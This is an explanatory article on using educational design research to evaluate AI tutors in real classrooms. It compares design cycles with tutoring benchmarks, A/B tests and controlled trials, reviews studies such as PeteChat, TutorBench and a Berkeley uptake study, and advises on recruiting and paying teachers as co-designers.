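# Educational design research as a way to evaluate AI tools in real classrooms, and its limits

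## What educational design research is and how it differs from other tests of an AI tool

Educational design research is a way of developing a teaching tool while studying it in real classrooms, through repeated rounds of design, use, analysis and revision. Many authors call it design-based research. It dates from the early 1990s, and researchers now apply it to tools built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

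In one round of educational design research, a mathematics teacher and a researcher might give a class of fourteen-year-olds an AI chatbot that offers hints as they work through a sheet of equations. Most of the sheets come back correct, but when the teacher and researcher read the saved chats, they find that many students pasted in the question, asked for the answer and copied it down. Before the next lesson, the researcher rewrites the chatbot's instructions so that it asks for the student's own first step before it helps. The teacher rewrites the sheet, which had asked only for final answers. Students now get a worked solution containing a mistake, which they have to find and explain. In the next lesson, the teacher and researcher will check whether students write anything of their own before they turn to the chatbot.

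That is a design cycle, one round of designing or revising a tool, using it in class, analysing what happened and deciding what to change. Judged by the sheets alone, the lesson would have looked like a success. Half of the repair was a change to the task, which adjusting the software could not have achieved.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, describe PeteChat, an AI tutor for an undergraduate Python course. In autumn 2025 they let students use a version with no restrictions on giving answers, then sorted all 284 messages from 31 conversations by type. Of the 142 messages that students wrote, 10 asked outright for a solution and 19 tested what the system would let them do. In the homework conversations, the share of these testing messages rose to 22%. The tutor sometimes gave the full solution. Only two messages showed a student reflecting on their own work, and none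 showed a student using a hint (this version had no instructions to lead with hints, so there may have been few to use). In response, the team added limits on homework answers, hints before solutions, and prompts to set goals and reflect.

Students asked outright for answers less often in this study than in the imagined lesson, and the study covers only 31 conversations from one course. Li and colleagues explain why they redesigned the tutor but report no student outcomes, so it is still unknown whether the redesign helped anyone learn.

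### From the laboratory to the classroom

Educational design research began when a psychologist found that her laboratory methods did not carry over readily to classrooms. In *Design Experiments*, Brown (1992) describes herself as a classic learning theorist, used to studying "subjects" (rats, children, sophomores) in strictly controlled laboratories. By then she was trying to turn inner-city grade-school classes into communities in which students took charge of much of their own learning. A laboratory study of learning isolates one factor and holds the rest constant, but Brown had to orchestrate every aspect of a stretch of the school day, and in a classroom a new task also changes what the teacher does and what students say to each other. So she took her model from design sciences such as aeronautics, where people build a thing and study how it behaves.

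In *Design research*, Collins and Joseph (2004) trace the term "design experiments" to two 1992 articles, one by Brown and one by Allan Collins, and give the purpose as testing and refining designs based on earlier research. In 2003, a leading journal published a theme issue on the field, with contributions from both supporters and doubters. The issue, AERA's *Educational Researcher 32:1*, included a paper on design experiments by Paul Cobb and four co-authors, another on how such work might be combined with laboratory research, and a statement by a group called the Design-Based Research Collective.

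*Design-Based Research* (Design-Based Research Collective, 2003) describes a dilemma over what counts as "success". If success means being certain that a tool caused learning, researchers should study one setting closely, but they will then struggle to generalise. If it means that the tool could work anywhere, they should measure effects across many settings, but they will then not know how the tool and the setting produced the learning. The Collective's solution was to study the enactment, meaning how teachers and students actually used the tool and the activity around it, rather than how the designers planned it. On this view, the design and the setting produce a result together.

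The Collective borrowed a distinction from Brown and her colleague Joseph Campione that suits AI tools well. Every teacher reinterprets a design. A "productive adaptation" keeps the design's point and fits it to the class, while a "lethal mutation" loses the point altogether. With the same AI tutor, one teacher might make a productive adaptation by having students work alone for ten minutes before they open it, while another might make a lethal mutation by letting the class use it as an answer key.

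McKenney and Reeves (2020), in *Educational Design Research*, offer the model that many newcomers start from. It has three phases: analysis and exploration of the problem, design and construction of a solution, and evaluation and reflection. A project moves back and forth among these phases and has more contact with practice as it proceeds. Analysis comes first to counter "solutionism", the habit of reaching for a solution before understanding the problem. McKenney and Reeves wrote the article against this habit, and they recall Edison's 1922 promise that films would replace textbooks.

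One example of educational design research is a four-year doctoral project for the World Health Organization, which lacked good large-scale training for people who must keep vaccines cold in transit. The researcher, Vesper, reviewed the literature, examined the organisation's existing online courses and sat in on its current training. He then built a series of prototypes, which e-learning specialists appraised and content experts checked for risks. Only a mature version went to its intended users. The project produced a course, a design framework that the organisation reused elsewhere, and five journal articles.

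### What makes a study design research

Plenty of studies try out a new tool in a school and are something else. Four features mark educational design research out.

Educational design research takes place in a real course, where class time is limited, some students have missed the last lesson, and grades count. PeteChat's students were debugging their homework and preparing for an exam. That pressure is part of why they tested the tutor's limits, and paid volunteers in a lab would have had less reason to do so.

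Educational design research runs in repeated cycles. A single pilot that ends with a satisfaction survey is at most the first half of a cycle, because nobody has yet changed the design and studied it again. The PeteChat team treated each semester as a cycle, but cycles can be shorter. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) revised their design mid-semester as they saw students use ChatGPT as an answer generator, a validator or, less often, a partner in thinking.

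In educational design research, researchers share the work with practitioners. McKenney and Reeves say the method is an option only where close collaboration is feasible. A stronger form of this collaboration is co-design, in which teachers take part in decisions about the tool and its classroom use as well as giving opinions on it.

The last feature, and the one that studies most often lack, is that the project must produce both a better tool and some knowledge of why it works, in a form that people elsewhere can use. McKenney and Reeves write that research not intended to contribute to both theory and practice can be valuable, but it is not educational design research. Theory here is modest in scope. Svihla (2014), in *Advances in Design-Based Research*, repeats the description by Cobb and his co-authors of such theories as "humble", because each concerns how people learn one particular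 kind of thing. For the imagined lesson, the theory might be a claim that students who must commit to a first step copy less, along with an account of when that fails. Researchers often record such expectations beforehand in a conjecture map, which links features of a design to the classroom processes and outcomes they should produce.

McKenney and Reeves insist that educational design research is not a methodology, so its interviews, tests and statistics must meet the same standards as those in any other research. They also call it "fairly easy to do poorly and quite difficult to do well". Projects usually take years, so a team with only weeks should choose another approach. The people who judge the tool also helped to build it, and the Collective concedes that they regularly find themselves both advocate and critic. Partly for that reason, researchers dispute how far such a study can show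 that a tool caused a gain.

### Other ways to test the same tool

An AI tutor may go through several kinds of test before a school buys it, and people often use the results of one kind to answer a question that another was designed for. The table compares these tests.

| Test | Question it answers | Who takes part | What stays fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well does the system do on a set list of tasks? | Developers or evaluators; no class | The tasks and the scoring rule | The system under test |
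| Usability test | Can people work the tool, and where do they get stuck? | A handful of users, often one at a time | The tool during a session, and the things users try to do | The tool, between sessions |
| A/B test | Which of two versions does better on a chosen measure? | Many users, whom chance sorts into two groups | Both versions and the measure | The feature that differs |
| Action research | How can we improve matters here? | Teachers or other insiders, studying their own practice | The local problem | Anything the insiders control |
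| Controlled trial | Does getting the tool change results, on average? | Many students or classes; chance decides who gets the tool | The tool, the plan for its use and the measures | Who gets the tool |
| Educational design research | How does this tool help or fail in this class, and what would improve it? | Teachers, students and researchers | The learning goal and, as far as possible, the design within a cycle | The tool, the task, the classroom routine and the theory |

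The other tests in the table could have missed what went wrong in the imagined lesson, or why. The tutor would have scored very well on a benchmark of equations because it solved every one. It would also have passed a usability test, since students easily got what they wanted from it. An A/B test that counted correct worksheets might well have favored the version that gives answers away. A controlled trial with a proper test of learning at the end could have revealed the failure, months later and at some expense, but an average difference between groups would not have shown that the problem lay in the worksheet.

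Action research is the approach most similar to educational design research, and Svihla notes that people sometimes conflate the two. A teacher who noticed students copying could rewrite the worksheet without a researcher, and the class would be no worse off. In practice, design research differs because it must also produce knowledge that is useful outside that classroom. McKenney and Reeves advise authors who worry about the confusion to explain what their study contributes to theory and why it matters to readers with no connection to the school.

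A controlled trial tests a fixed version of a tool. The Collective describes how evaluators conventionally improve a programme over several rounds, then "freeze" it and measure the final version. Design researchers keep revising, which makes the tool better but the results harder to interpret, because students in March use a different version from the one students used in October. The Collective did not accept that every project should end in a randomised trial. It worried that a trial might judge an idea too early, and that trials are poorly suited to effects that depend on dozens of interacting local factors. It still saw the methods as complementary, and pointed to CoMPASS, a science-learning project that alternated between classroom studies and controlled experiments to find out which features of its software mattered. Combining the methods seems sensible for AI tools too. A design team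 can run a small A/B test within a cycle whenever its question is narrow enough.

### The tools, and why they will not hold still

AI tutors get most of the attention. Some, like PeteChat, come with a course's own materials and rules, while others are general chatbots that students or teachers use for tutoring. This second use is common. Liu, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Context*, cite an analysis in which "practical guidance", a category that includes tutoring and teaching, made up 29% of all ChatGPT interactions. Feedback and grading tools comment on a draft or propose a mark. Lesson-planning assistants write materials for teachers, who Liu and colleagues report are adopting AI quickly for this purpose, mainly to cut their workload. Other tools summarise a class's work before the lesson, showing the teacher, for example, that a third of the students have misread the same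 graph. These tools are also used in a wide range of settings. *Introduction to the Special Section on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a journal editorial, presents sixteen accounts of how designers worked with the technology in schools, universities, civic education and the expressive arts.

What a researcher has to observe depends on who receives the tool's output. An AI tutor or feedback tool gives its output to the student, so the researcher observes uptake, which is whether and how the student acts on that output. A lesson plan or class summary goes to the teacher and affects students only if it changes how the teacher teaches.

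All of these tools can give different replies to the same input, which older educational software mostly did not do. A conventional drill program gives the same message for the same wrong answer every time. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from a range of likely continuations, and most chatbots make that choice partly at random. Two students who type the same question can therefore get different replies, perhaps a hint for one and most of a solution for the other. The reply also depends on the conversation so far, any course documents the software looks up, and instructions that the developer or teacher has written and the student usually never sees. The student's wording matters too, so typing "Is my second line right?" gets very different help from typing "solve this".

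Liu and colleagues show how sensitive a model's choice of teaching strategies can be to details about the student. They asked a model to pick three strategies for a calculus student. With no information about the student, it favoured guided practice and worked examples. Given a profile of an anxious, discouraged first-year student, it chose to foster a "growth mindset" in every trial, which is a reasonable shift. They then removed one item at a time from a student profile and measured how far the model's choices moved. Their measure, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when each strategy comes up equally often with and without the item, to 1, when the two sets of choices have nothing in common. Less reasonably, removing a favourite hobby moved the choices by 0.273, more than removing the student's belief in their own ability (0.207) or their capacity to keep up effort (0.080).

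Some of the difference between two batches of replies is noise, because even batches generated from the same prompt will rarely match exactly. The test also used invented profiles rather than real students. Still, a detail that should not affect the replies apparently can, and real students give such details all the time.

A classroom study tests a particular version of a model, with particular instructions and materials, used by students with particular habits. "ChatGPT" or "an AI tutor" is too loose a name for that combination. A team needs to write down all of these details and keep the interaction record, the stored exchanges between students and the tool. A few good transcripts will not establish how the tutor usually behaves.

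A company may also update the model itself, sometimes in the middle of a term. The PeteChat team can decide when to replace its model because it runs an openly available one on the university's own computers, chiefly for privacy, but most schools cannot do that. The problem is older than chatbots. Hoadley and Campos (2022), in *Design-based research*, point out that even a large number of studies on teaching over Zoom in 2019 would have left teachers ill-prepared for 2020, because the software, the etiquette and the students' circumstances all changed at once. They ask whether a result about classroom technology is a finding about how people learn or an evaluation of one arrangement under conditions that won't recur. They recall that research on multimedia teaching gave inconsistent answers for years and made progress once researchers studied how people take in words and pictures rather than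 the media themselves. A well-supported account of why students stopped copying has a fair chance of still holding after a tutor is updated, while a score gain from one version may not.

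## Choosing the questions a classroom can answer and a benchmark cannot

A design team gets only so many lessons with a class, so it should not use them for questions it could answer outside the classroom. For example, the team can use a benchmark to check in an afternoon whether a chatbot correctly solves the equations on the worksheet. Since 2024, researchers have also built benchmarks that score how well a model teaches, and anyone planning a classroom study needs to know what these do and don't measure.

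### How a tutoring benchmark works

Most tutoring benchmarks begin with a stored conversation in which a student has just made a mistake. For example, a tutor asks for 5 times 6 and the student answers 50. The model under test writes the tutor's next reply, and people or another model score that reply against a rubric. The student never reads the reply, and in some data sets the student is played by a language model.

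*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRBench, a benchmark built from 192 tutoring conversations in school mathematics. Four trained annotators labelled 1,596 replies from seven models and from human tutors on eight dimensions. A good reply recognises the student's mistake, shows where it is, withholds the answer, gives correct guidance, makes the next step clear, fits what the student has said, encourages the student and sounds natural. The score on each dimension is the percentage of replies that received the desired label. GPT-4 recognised the mistake in 94% of its replies but gave away the answer in about 47%. Expert human tutors recognised the mistake less often, in 76% of replies, but gave away the answer in 9%.

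Human raters are slow and expensive, so *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to rate replies to students. It ranked an expert teacher's reply above a novice's reply to the same student 84% of the time. The study used this rating model to compare other models' replies with those of real teachers, and separately tested whether those models could solve a problem or find the first wrong step in a student's work. One model specialised for mathematics solved 88% of the problems, but the rating model ranked its replies above the teachers' only 6% of the time.

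In *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), subject experts wrote a separate rubric for each of 1,490 samples from high-school science, mathematics and computing. More than half of the samples include an image, such as a photo of a student's handwritten work. A reply earns 5 points for meeting a critical criterion and 1 for meeting a minor one. It loses 5 points for some faults, such as giving the final answer when the student needed a hint. The score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn. If a rubric has two critical criteria and three minor ones, worth 13 points, a reply that meets all five but also gives away the answer scores (13 − 5) / 13, or 62%.

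A model also does the marking in TutorBench, and it agreed with the experts slightly more often (0.78) than they agreed with each other (0.75). That is reassuring for TutorBench but does not carry over to other rubrics. When Maurya and colleagues tried two smaller models as judges on MRBench, most of the correlations with the human labels were negative. A team that wants to use a model for marking has to check the model's marks against human marks on the team's own rubric.

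### Where models stood in 2026

The MRBench and MathTutorBench papers report scores for models from 2024, which are little help in choosing a tool now. TutorBench has a public leaderboard, but in late November 2026 Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page listed no model released after the spring. Muse Spark was first with 68.6%, GPT-5.4 Pro was second with 56.6%, and most of the rest scored between 45% and 56%. Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.7%.

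These scores come from a deliberately hard test, since the developers kept only samples on which at least three of five strong models had scored below 50%. A score of 55% therefore does not mean that a tutor fails students almost half the time. But *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also found a weakness in teaching. Leading models excelled at school mathematics tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles.

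*TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, covers newer models and is closer to a real lesson. Experienced teachers read transcripts of one-to-one tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7 and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier and pushing the child to think harder. A model then took over as tutor for five turns, with another model playing the child. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tended to help too much when they were told little more than to tutor well. All seven did better when the instructions explicitly described this choice.

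At the same moments, the human tutors had made the appropriate move less often than any model with the fuller instructions, but the comparison is unfair because the teachers had picked moments that a tutor could have handled better. The effect of the instructions matters more to a design team, because the prompt is one of the things the team will change, and a leaderboard ranks models under someone else's prompt.

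Scoring one reply at a time can penalize an AI tutor for waiting for the student to respond. Srinivasa and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI built for learning. It scored 46.9%, against 55.3% for the plain GPT-5 model. Some of its replies were thinner, and in one example it told a student that a wrong solution was correct. But it also lost marks because it often gave only part of an explanation and ended with a question for the student. In a classroom that might be the better approach, depending on whether the student answers.

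### Students who do not play along

In benchmark conversations, the student usually answers the tutor's questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, using 9,490 chats from nine data sets. "Scaffolding" is help that leads students towards a solution in steps they take themselves. For each student turn, a model judged whether the student took up the tutor's question or hint, or bypassed it. The uptake score runs from −1, when the student sets the agenda, to +1, when the student follows the tutor's lead.

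The conversations in MathTutorBench averaged 0.80. Two chatbots that real university students used, both instructed to guide rather than tell, averaged 0.36 and 0.30. A third, from Khan Academy, scored 0.68, but that data set is a selection of good examples. Two chatbots without such instructions scored near zero. The exact values are uncertain, since human raters agreed with about 79% of the judge's scores in a check of 282 chats, but scoring errors can't explain a gap as large as that between 0.80 and 0.30. A tutor's benchmark score describes how it behaves with a cooperative student.

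Neagu and colleagues do not think students who bypass a hint are always shirking. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what they need. Someone reading only the chat often can't tell these students apart from one who wants the homework finished, but someone who was in the room, or who spoke briefly with the student afterwards, might be able to.

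### The Berkeley study: one model, two sets of instructions

Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, evaluated the same AI tutors with both a benchmark's rubric and a measure of uptake. They studied an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 1,000 students a semester. Students submit code as often as they like, and an automatic checker shows which tests it passes. Whenever a submission fails a test, an AI tutor adds a written comment. The course stores each version of the code with its comment, so the researchers could see what a student changed next.

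In autumn 2024 the tutor received the problem, the student's code, the checker's output and the student's earlier attempts, with instructions to guide the next step. For autumn 2025 the team added two stages, in which the model first picked likely misconceptions from an instructor-written list and then wrote a comment aimed at them. Both tutors ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their prompts. The researchers compared them on ten problems used in both years, with 3,188 submissions from 681 students in the first year and 7,047 from 958 in the second.

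They began with the eight MRBench dimensions, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first tutor withheld the answer in 93.95% of messages and the second in 99.65%. The second was also better at recognising the mistake (98.2% against 94.2%) and locating it (95.8% against 90.0%), and was slightly more consistent with the student's earlier work. Both tutors scored 88% to 90% on guidance and on making the next step clear, and at or near 100% on tone and naturalness. With thousands of messages, even small gaps are statistically significant, but a team looking only at this rubric would conclude that both tutors were good and the second was a little better.

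To measure uptake, GPT-4.1 compared the code before and after each message, one sentence of the message at a time. A sentence got *rel* = 1 if it seemed to have influenced the student's edit, and 0 if not. If *rel* was 1, the sentence also got *succ* = 1 when the student had made the suggested change correctly. For a message of M sentences:

Share acted on = (sum of *rel*) / M

Share applied correctly = (sum of *succ*) / (sum of *rel*)

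Take an invented student whose function should count the even numbers in a list. It contains three errors, and the tutor sends five sentences.

| Sentence in the message | What the student changed | *rel* | *succ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| You've set up the loop well. | Nothing | 0 | – |
| The function returns inside the loop, so it stops after one number. | Moved the return below the loop | 1 | 1 |
| The loop also leaves out the last number in the list. | Extended the loop, but one place too far | 1 | 0 |
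| Your test picks out odd numbers, and the task asks for even ones. | Corrected the test | 1 | 1 |
| Try working through the list 2, 4 by hand. | Nothing visible | 0 | – |

The student acted on three of the five sentences, or 60%, and applied two of those three correctly, or 67%. If the tutor dropped the opening praise, the share acted on would rise to three out of four, or 75%, even though the student had done nothing differently. The last sentence counts as ignored, though the student may have worked through the list on paper and found two of the errors that way.

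On these scores the Berkeley tutors came apart.

| Assignment | Acted on, 2024 | Acted on, 2025 | Applied correctly, 2024 | Applied correctly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 32.6% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 82.4% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 84.9% | 47.7% | 52.7% |

The share of feedback acted on rose by 9 to 21 points on every assignment. Correct application more than doubled on assignment 1, from 26.3% to 56.0%, and fell on assignment 4, from 60.2% to 55.6%. The differences on assignments 3 and 5 could easily be due to chance.

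The drop on assignment 4 may be less bad than it looks, because the second score covers only the advice that students tried to use, and in 2025 they tried to use more of it. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of the share of all advice that students applied correctly, which rose from about 44% to 48%. The estimate is rough because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. A design team would still want to know why students who act on nearly all the advice get almost half of it wrong. The second tutor's comments made the next step less clear on the later assignments, so the team would look there first.

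Students acted on more of a message when it met the rubric's standards, but they were hardly more likely to apply it correctly. The exception was messages that gave away the answer, which students applied correctly more often. When the first tutor gave away the answer, students correctly applied 67.8% of what they acted on, compared with 50.9% when it didn't. For the second tutor the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, but the 79.4% is unreliable because it comes from so few messages (at most 25, judging by the percentages). Students probably copied the answers. A team that tuned its tutor only to raise correct application would therefore end up with a tutor that gives answers away.

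### What the Berkeley numbers can bear

Students could rate each comment from 1 to 5, and did so for about 38% of submissions. Niousha and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as "helpful" and used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a helpful rating change with each predictor. They fitted one model with the rubric labels, one with the two uptake scores and one with both, each allowing for the difference between the years. In the uptake model, the odds were about 1.5 times as high when students acted on all of a comment's sentences as when they acted on none (a coefficient of 0.420), and about 1.2 times as high when they applied all correctly rather than none (0.187). So a comment with an even chance of a helpful rating if the student acted on none of it would have about a 60% chance if the student acted on all of it. In the combined model, correct guidance was associated with higher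 odds of a helpful rating (0.349). Recognising the mistake was associated with lower odds (−0.524), and the checker had already told these students that something was wrong.

The paper concludes that uptake is more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than teaching quality is, but this seems to overstate the difference. Pseudo-R², which measures how much the predictors improve a model's fit (0 means no improvement), was 0.0048 for the rubric, 0.0047 for uptake and 0.0064 for both together. The uptake coefficients are steadier, but neither set of scores predicts well whether a student will find a comment helpful. The rating scale may also have created some of the link, since its top two options mention whether the student's errors were fixed.

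The two tutors ran a year apart with different students, and the 2025 class may have had more practice with chatbots. Niousha and colleagues say the next step is to assign both tutors at random within one semester. The model used as a judge is another limitation, because two people checked its labels on only 20 interactions. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The model's agreement with the two people was 0.67 and 0.76 on whether a student acted on a sentence, and at least 0.80 on whether the change was correct. On the teaching rubric, it was only 0.65 and 0.44. Twenty interactions are too few to show whether the model's judgments are biased toward one tutor's style.

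A harder problem is that an edit can match a comment the student never read. These students could also see which tests had failed, and many would have found the bug anyway. The second tutor located mistakes more accurately, so its comments would more often match what students were already about to fix. A team could measure this effect by generating comments for every failed submission, hiding a random few, and scoring the students' next edits against the hidden ones. Any "uptake" of hidden comments is coincidence, and the team can compare it with the uptake of comments that students were shown.

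Uptake and helpfulness ratings don't measure learning. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in a university AI course by how much of the work each reply did for the student. The level of help was related to what students did next in the chat, but it added little to predictions of their scores on three later exams once the analysis accounted for earlier achievement and behavior in the conversations. More than 95% of the replies gave explanations or solutions, leaving very few hints for comparison, so the study can't show whether a tutor that gives less help would lead to better exam results.

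### The benchmark as a gate

A benchmark is still worth running. It is cheap, a team can rerun it after each model update, and the team can find out that a tutor is bad without having a child use it. Macina and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to choose which models to take into studies with people, and say that it does not replace those studies. The American Institutes for Research plans the same order for teachers' tools in *Evaluating and Comparing AI Tools for Teachers*, with benchmarks first, then a virtual testbed, then a try-out with real schools.

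Even a small benchmark can keep a team from choosing a poor model. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 17 scenarios from a middle-school course in which children program robots with blocks. Overall scores ranged from 49% to 89%, and a model's size was a poor guide to its score. One with 8 billion parameters scored 77%, while one with 30 billion scored 52%. Some weaker models made up functions the blocks do not have. With only 17 scenarios, the gap between second and third place (79% and 78%) means little, but a team can safely drop the models at the bottom.

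A model can do well in an expert review before launch and still have many of its answers deleted in a real course. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on past questions and answers from the forum of a calculus course at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Five calculus instructors judged its answers to 150 representative questions and found 75.3% fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. In autumn 2025 the model went live on the forum, where the instructor reviewed each answer within about a day. By late November students had asked 569 questions. The instructor approved 26.3% of the answers unchanged, added a comment to 27.6%, edited 1.4% and deleted 44.7%.

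Most of the deleted answers were correct but too complicated for the student, or they answered a different question from the one the student meant. The 150-question test had given some warning of this, because the instructors had also judged whether each answer gave the kind of help the student wanted, and fewer than half fully did. These judgments predicted trouble better than correctness did. Other problems appeared only in use. Many students posted photos of their notes, which the model could not read until the team added a step to convert them to text.

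For its own gate, a team can start with student mistakes from last year's work on the same topic. It should put each one several times, because replies vary, through the exact tool that students will get, with its instructions and course materials. Some of the scripted students should be uncooperative, like the ones who tested PeteChat's limits. Two teachers can agree beforehand which failures rule the tool out, then mark the replies on a few criteria. The work is modest. The EPFL instructor took about three and a half hours to judge one model's answers to 40 questions.

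A clean result from a small gate justifies only limited confidence. If a team checks n replies and finds no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 150 clean replies, that is 2%. A class of 30 students who each send ten messages gets 300 replies, and at that rate about six would be serious failures. Passing the gate makes it reasonable to let students use the tool while a teacher watches, but the team still has to read the interaction record after the first lesson.

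### Sorting the questions

A team can use a benchmark for questions it can answer by looking only at the tool's replies. If the answer depends on what a student or teacher does after reading a reply, the team needs to study the question in a classroom.

| Question | Where to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the tool's mathematics right on our worksheet? | Benchmark |
| Does it keep back the answer when a student demands it three times? | Benchmark, with scripted students |
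| Which model gives the best hints under our instructions? | Benchmark, with teachers marking |
| Do students open the tool at all? | Classroom |
| Do students try a step of their own after a hint? | Classroom |
| Do they use it differently when the work counts towards a grade? | Classroom |
| Does the teacher change the lesson after reading the tool's summary of the class? | Classroom |
| Can an hour with the tool teach a willing student something? | Experiment with recruited learners |

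The last row is included because a study of learning does not always need a class. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) recruited students online and tested the effect of an hour of tutoring between two practice tests for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Across 2,383 students, those with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those with no tutor. Their gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with a human tutor, although the equivalence did not hold for the verbal section alone. This is strong evidence that current models can teach people who make an effort. The study excluded sessions that showed low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs, which is sensible for a study of what a tutor can do.

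In a school, students who don't use an AI tutor are still part of the result. The National Student Support Accelerator (2026), a Stanford group that studies tutoring, cites a study of AI-only tutoring in which 40% to 47% of students never logged in, so the tutor's replies could not have affected them.

Many questions are too vague to sort at first. Before booking any lessons, a team asking "Is the tutor effective?" has to separate what it can test at a desk from what it can test only in a classroom. For the equation-solving class, the desk part might be whether the chatbot's first reply to a pasted question contains the solution. The classroom part might be whether students write a line of their own between the first hint and their next message, and whether they still do so the night before the sheet is due. The team should then say what it would change if the answer were no. If it would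 keep the same tool, task and routine either way, the question can wait.

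## Recruiting teachers and dividing the work with them

Once a team has settled on a classroom question, it needs teachers who will use the tool in their lessons and help decide what to change afterwards. It has to work out which teachers to ask, how many, what they will decide, how much time they will give, how to pay them and who may stop the trial. Most of these choices depend on what the teachers will decide. A teacher who only answers a survey needs ten minutes, while one who helps rewrite a chatbot's instructions every week needs hours of paid time.

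### Consulting, co-designing and leading

EdTech Hub, which works on education technology in low- and middle-income countries, published a toolkit in 2026 that describes four roles for teachers. A team studies "subjects" to learn about their work. "Testers" react to what the team has built, "stakeholders" shape the list of what to build next, and "product owners" decide what the tool is for. Teachers are consulted when they are subjects or testers. They begin to co-design the tool as stakeholders, and they lead the design as product owners.

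The toolkit also describes five stages at which teachers can take part. They can show the team what their working day is like (understand), come up with ideas (generate), refine the tool (iterate), explain what the usage data mean (validate) and introduce the tool to colleagues (champion). A teacher's role may change between stages, so someone who chose the problem may have no say in when a company releases the tool.

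Sparks (2025), in *Want Teachers to Learn How to Use AI for Instruction?*, describes a Californian programme in which school staff took the lead. More than 80 teachers and administrators from 18 schools attended six training sessions on how generative AI works, and built and tested their own tools. One team made an app that turns a teacher's account of a student's bad behaviour into a reading passage with questions for the student and a letter to the parents. A teacher on the team said the app took weeks of trial and error to get right.

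Few schools can spare that much time. For the chatbot that helps with equations, the team might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What the lesson should teach | Teacher |
| When students may open the chatbot | Teacher |
| What the chatbot's instructions say | Teacher and researcher, after the developer explains what is feasible |
| Which data to collect | Researcher, within limits the school sets |
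| What to change after a cycle | Teacher and researcher |
| Whether to stop using the chatbot in a lesson | Teacher alone |
| Whether to end the trial | Teacher or head, without the company's consent |

Teachers should also hear at the start which decisions someone else has already made. EdTech Hub's *Behind the Screen* (2026) gives an example from Rwanda, where Rising Academies was developing Tari, a WhatsApp assistant, with teachers. Early versions worked in both Kinyarwanda and English. The education ministry then asked for English only, because schools were switching from teaching in French to teaching in English.

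### From the invitation to the agreement

The teachers should differ in ways that might change how the tool works. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) reports on a two-day meeting of 61 American mathematics educators in June 2025. The researchers chose the participants from more than 300 applicants to get a spread of grade levels, roles, schools and attitudes to AI. The participants' views varied so much that the researchers warn developers against relying on a small convenience sample. A team in a single school has less choice, but it can invite the teacher of the class that struggles most and at least one person who expects the chatbot to fail.

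How many teachers a team needs depends on the task. EdTech Hub suggests 20 to 30 for a design workshop, 5 to 15 for a review of usage data, and 4 to 8 for a round of classroom experiments. In a first design cycle, one researcher may be able to observe only three or four teachers properly.

The invitation should state how many hours the work will take. Suppose three teachers each attend a two-hour planning meeting and a two-hour review, and spend an hour a week for the six weeks in between reading chats and agreeing on changes. That is 10 hours each and 30 in all, before any extra lesson preparation. For classroom experiments, EdTech Hub recommends using meetings that teachers already have, such as subject groups, which saves some of this time.

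The school or the project should pay for those hours or for someone to cover the teacher's lessons. Demszky and colleagues' summit offered travel support and continuing education credit, and teachers who gave interviews months later received gift cards. Payment should not depend on finishing the trial, because that would give a teacher who thinks the tool is harming the class a reason to keep quiet.

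Everyone should agree in writing on which events would halt the whole trial until someone has investigated, such as the chatbot giving a student dangerous advice or an outsider getting hold of the chats. A teacher can still stop a lesson on a hunch.

### Three methods, step by step

**School immersion** suits a team that has not built anything yet. Two to four team members spend two to four weeks in a group of schools. They first write down what they believe teachers' main problems are, then agree with school leaders on real jobs to do, such as taking the register, preparing a lesson or phoning a parent. They record what they see and hear separately from how they interpret it. At the end of each day, they discuss which of their assumptions were wrong.

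The Pakistani organisation Taleemabad did this for a month before it built Lesson Genie, a lesson-planning assistant. Its staff had assumed that most teachers taught one grade at a time, but some were managing all five at once. Planning for several grades became the main design problem. The staff also saw that teachers were already using WhatsApp to cope, which was one reason they built the assistant on WhatsApp.

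**The superpowers exercise** takes 5 to 15 teachers less than an hour. The facilitator does not mention AI, which keeps teachers from asking only for what they think a developer can build. Each teacher imagines having a superpower in their own classroom tomorrow and spends five minutes writing or drawing it alone, so the most confident person does not set the direction. The teachers then take turns describing their superpowers, and the facilitator may ask each one when in the past week they most wanted theirs. The group sorts the answers into clusters and turns each cluster into a question that several designs could answer.

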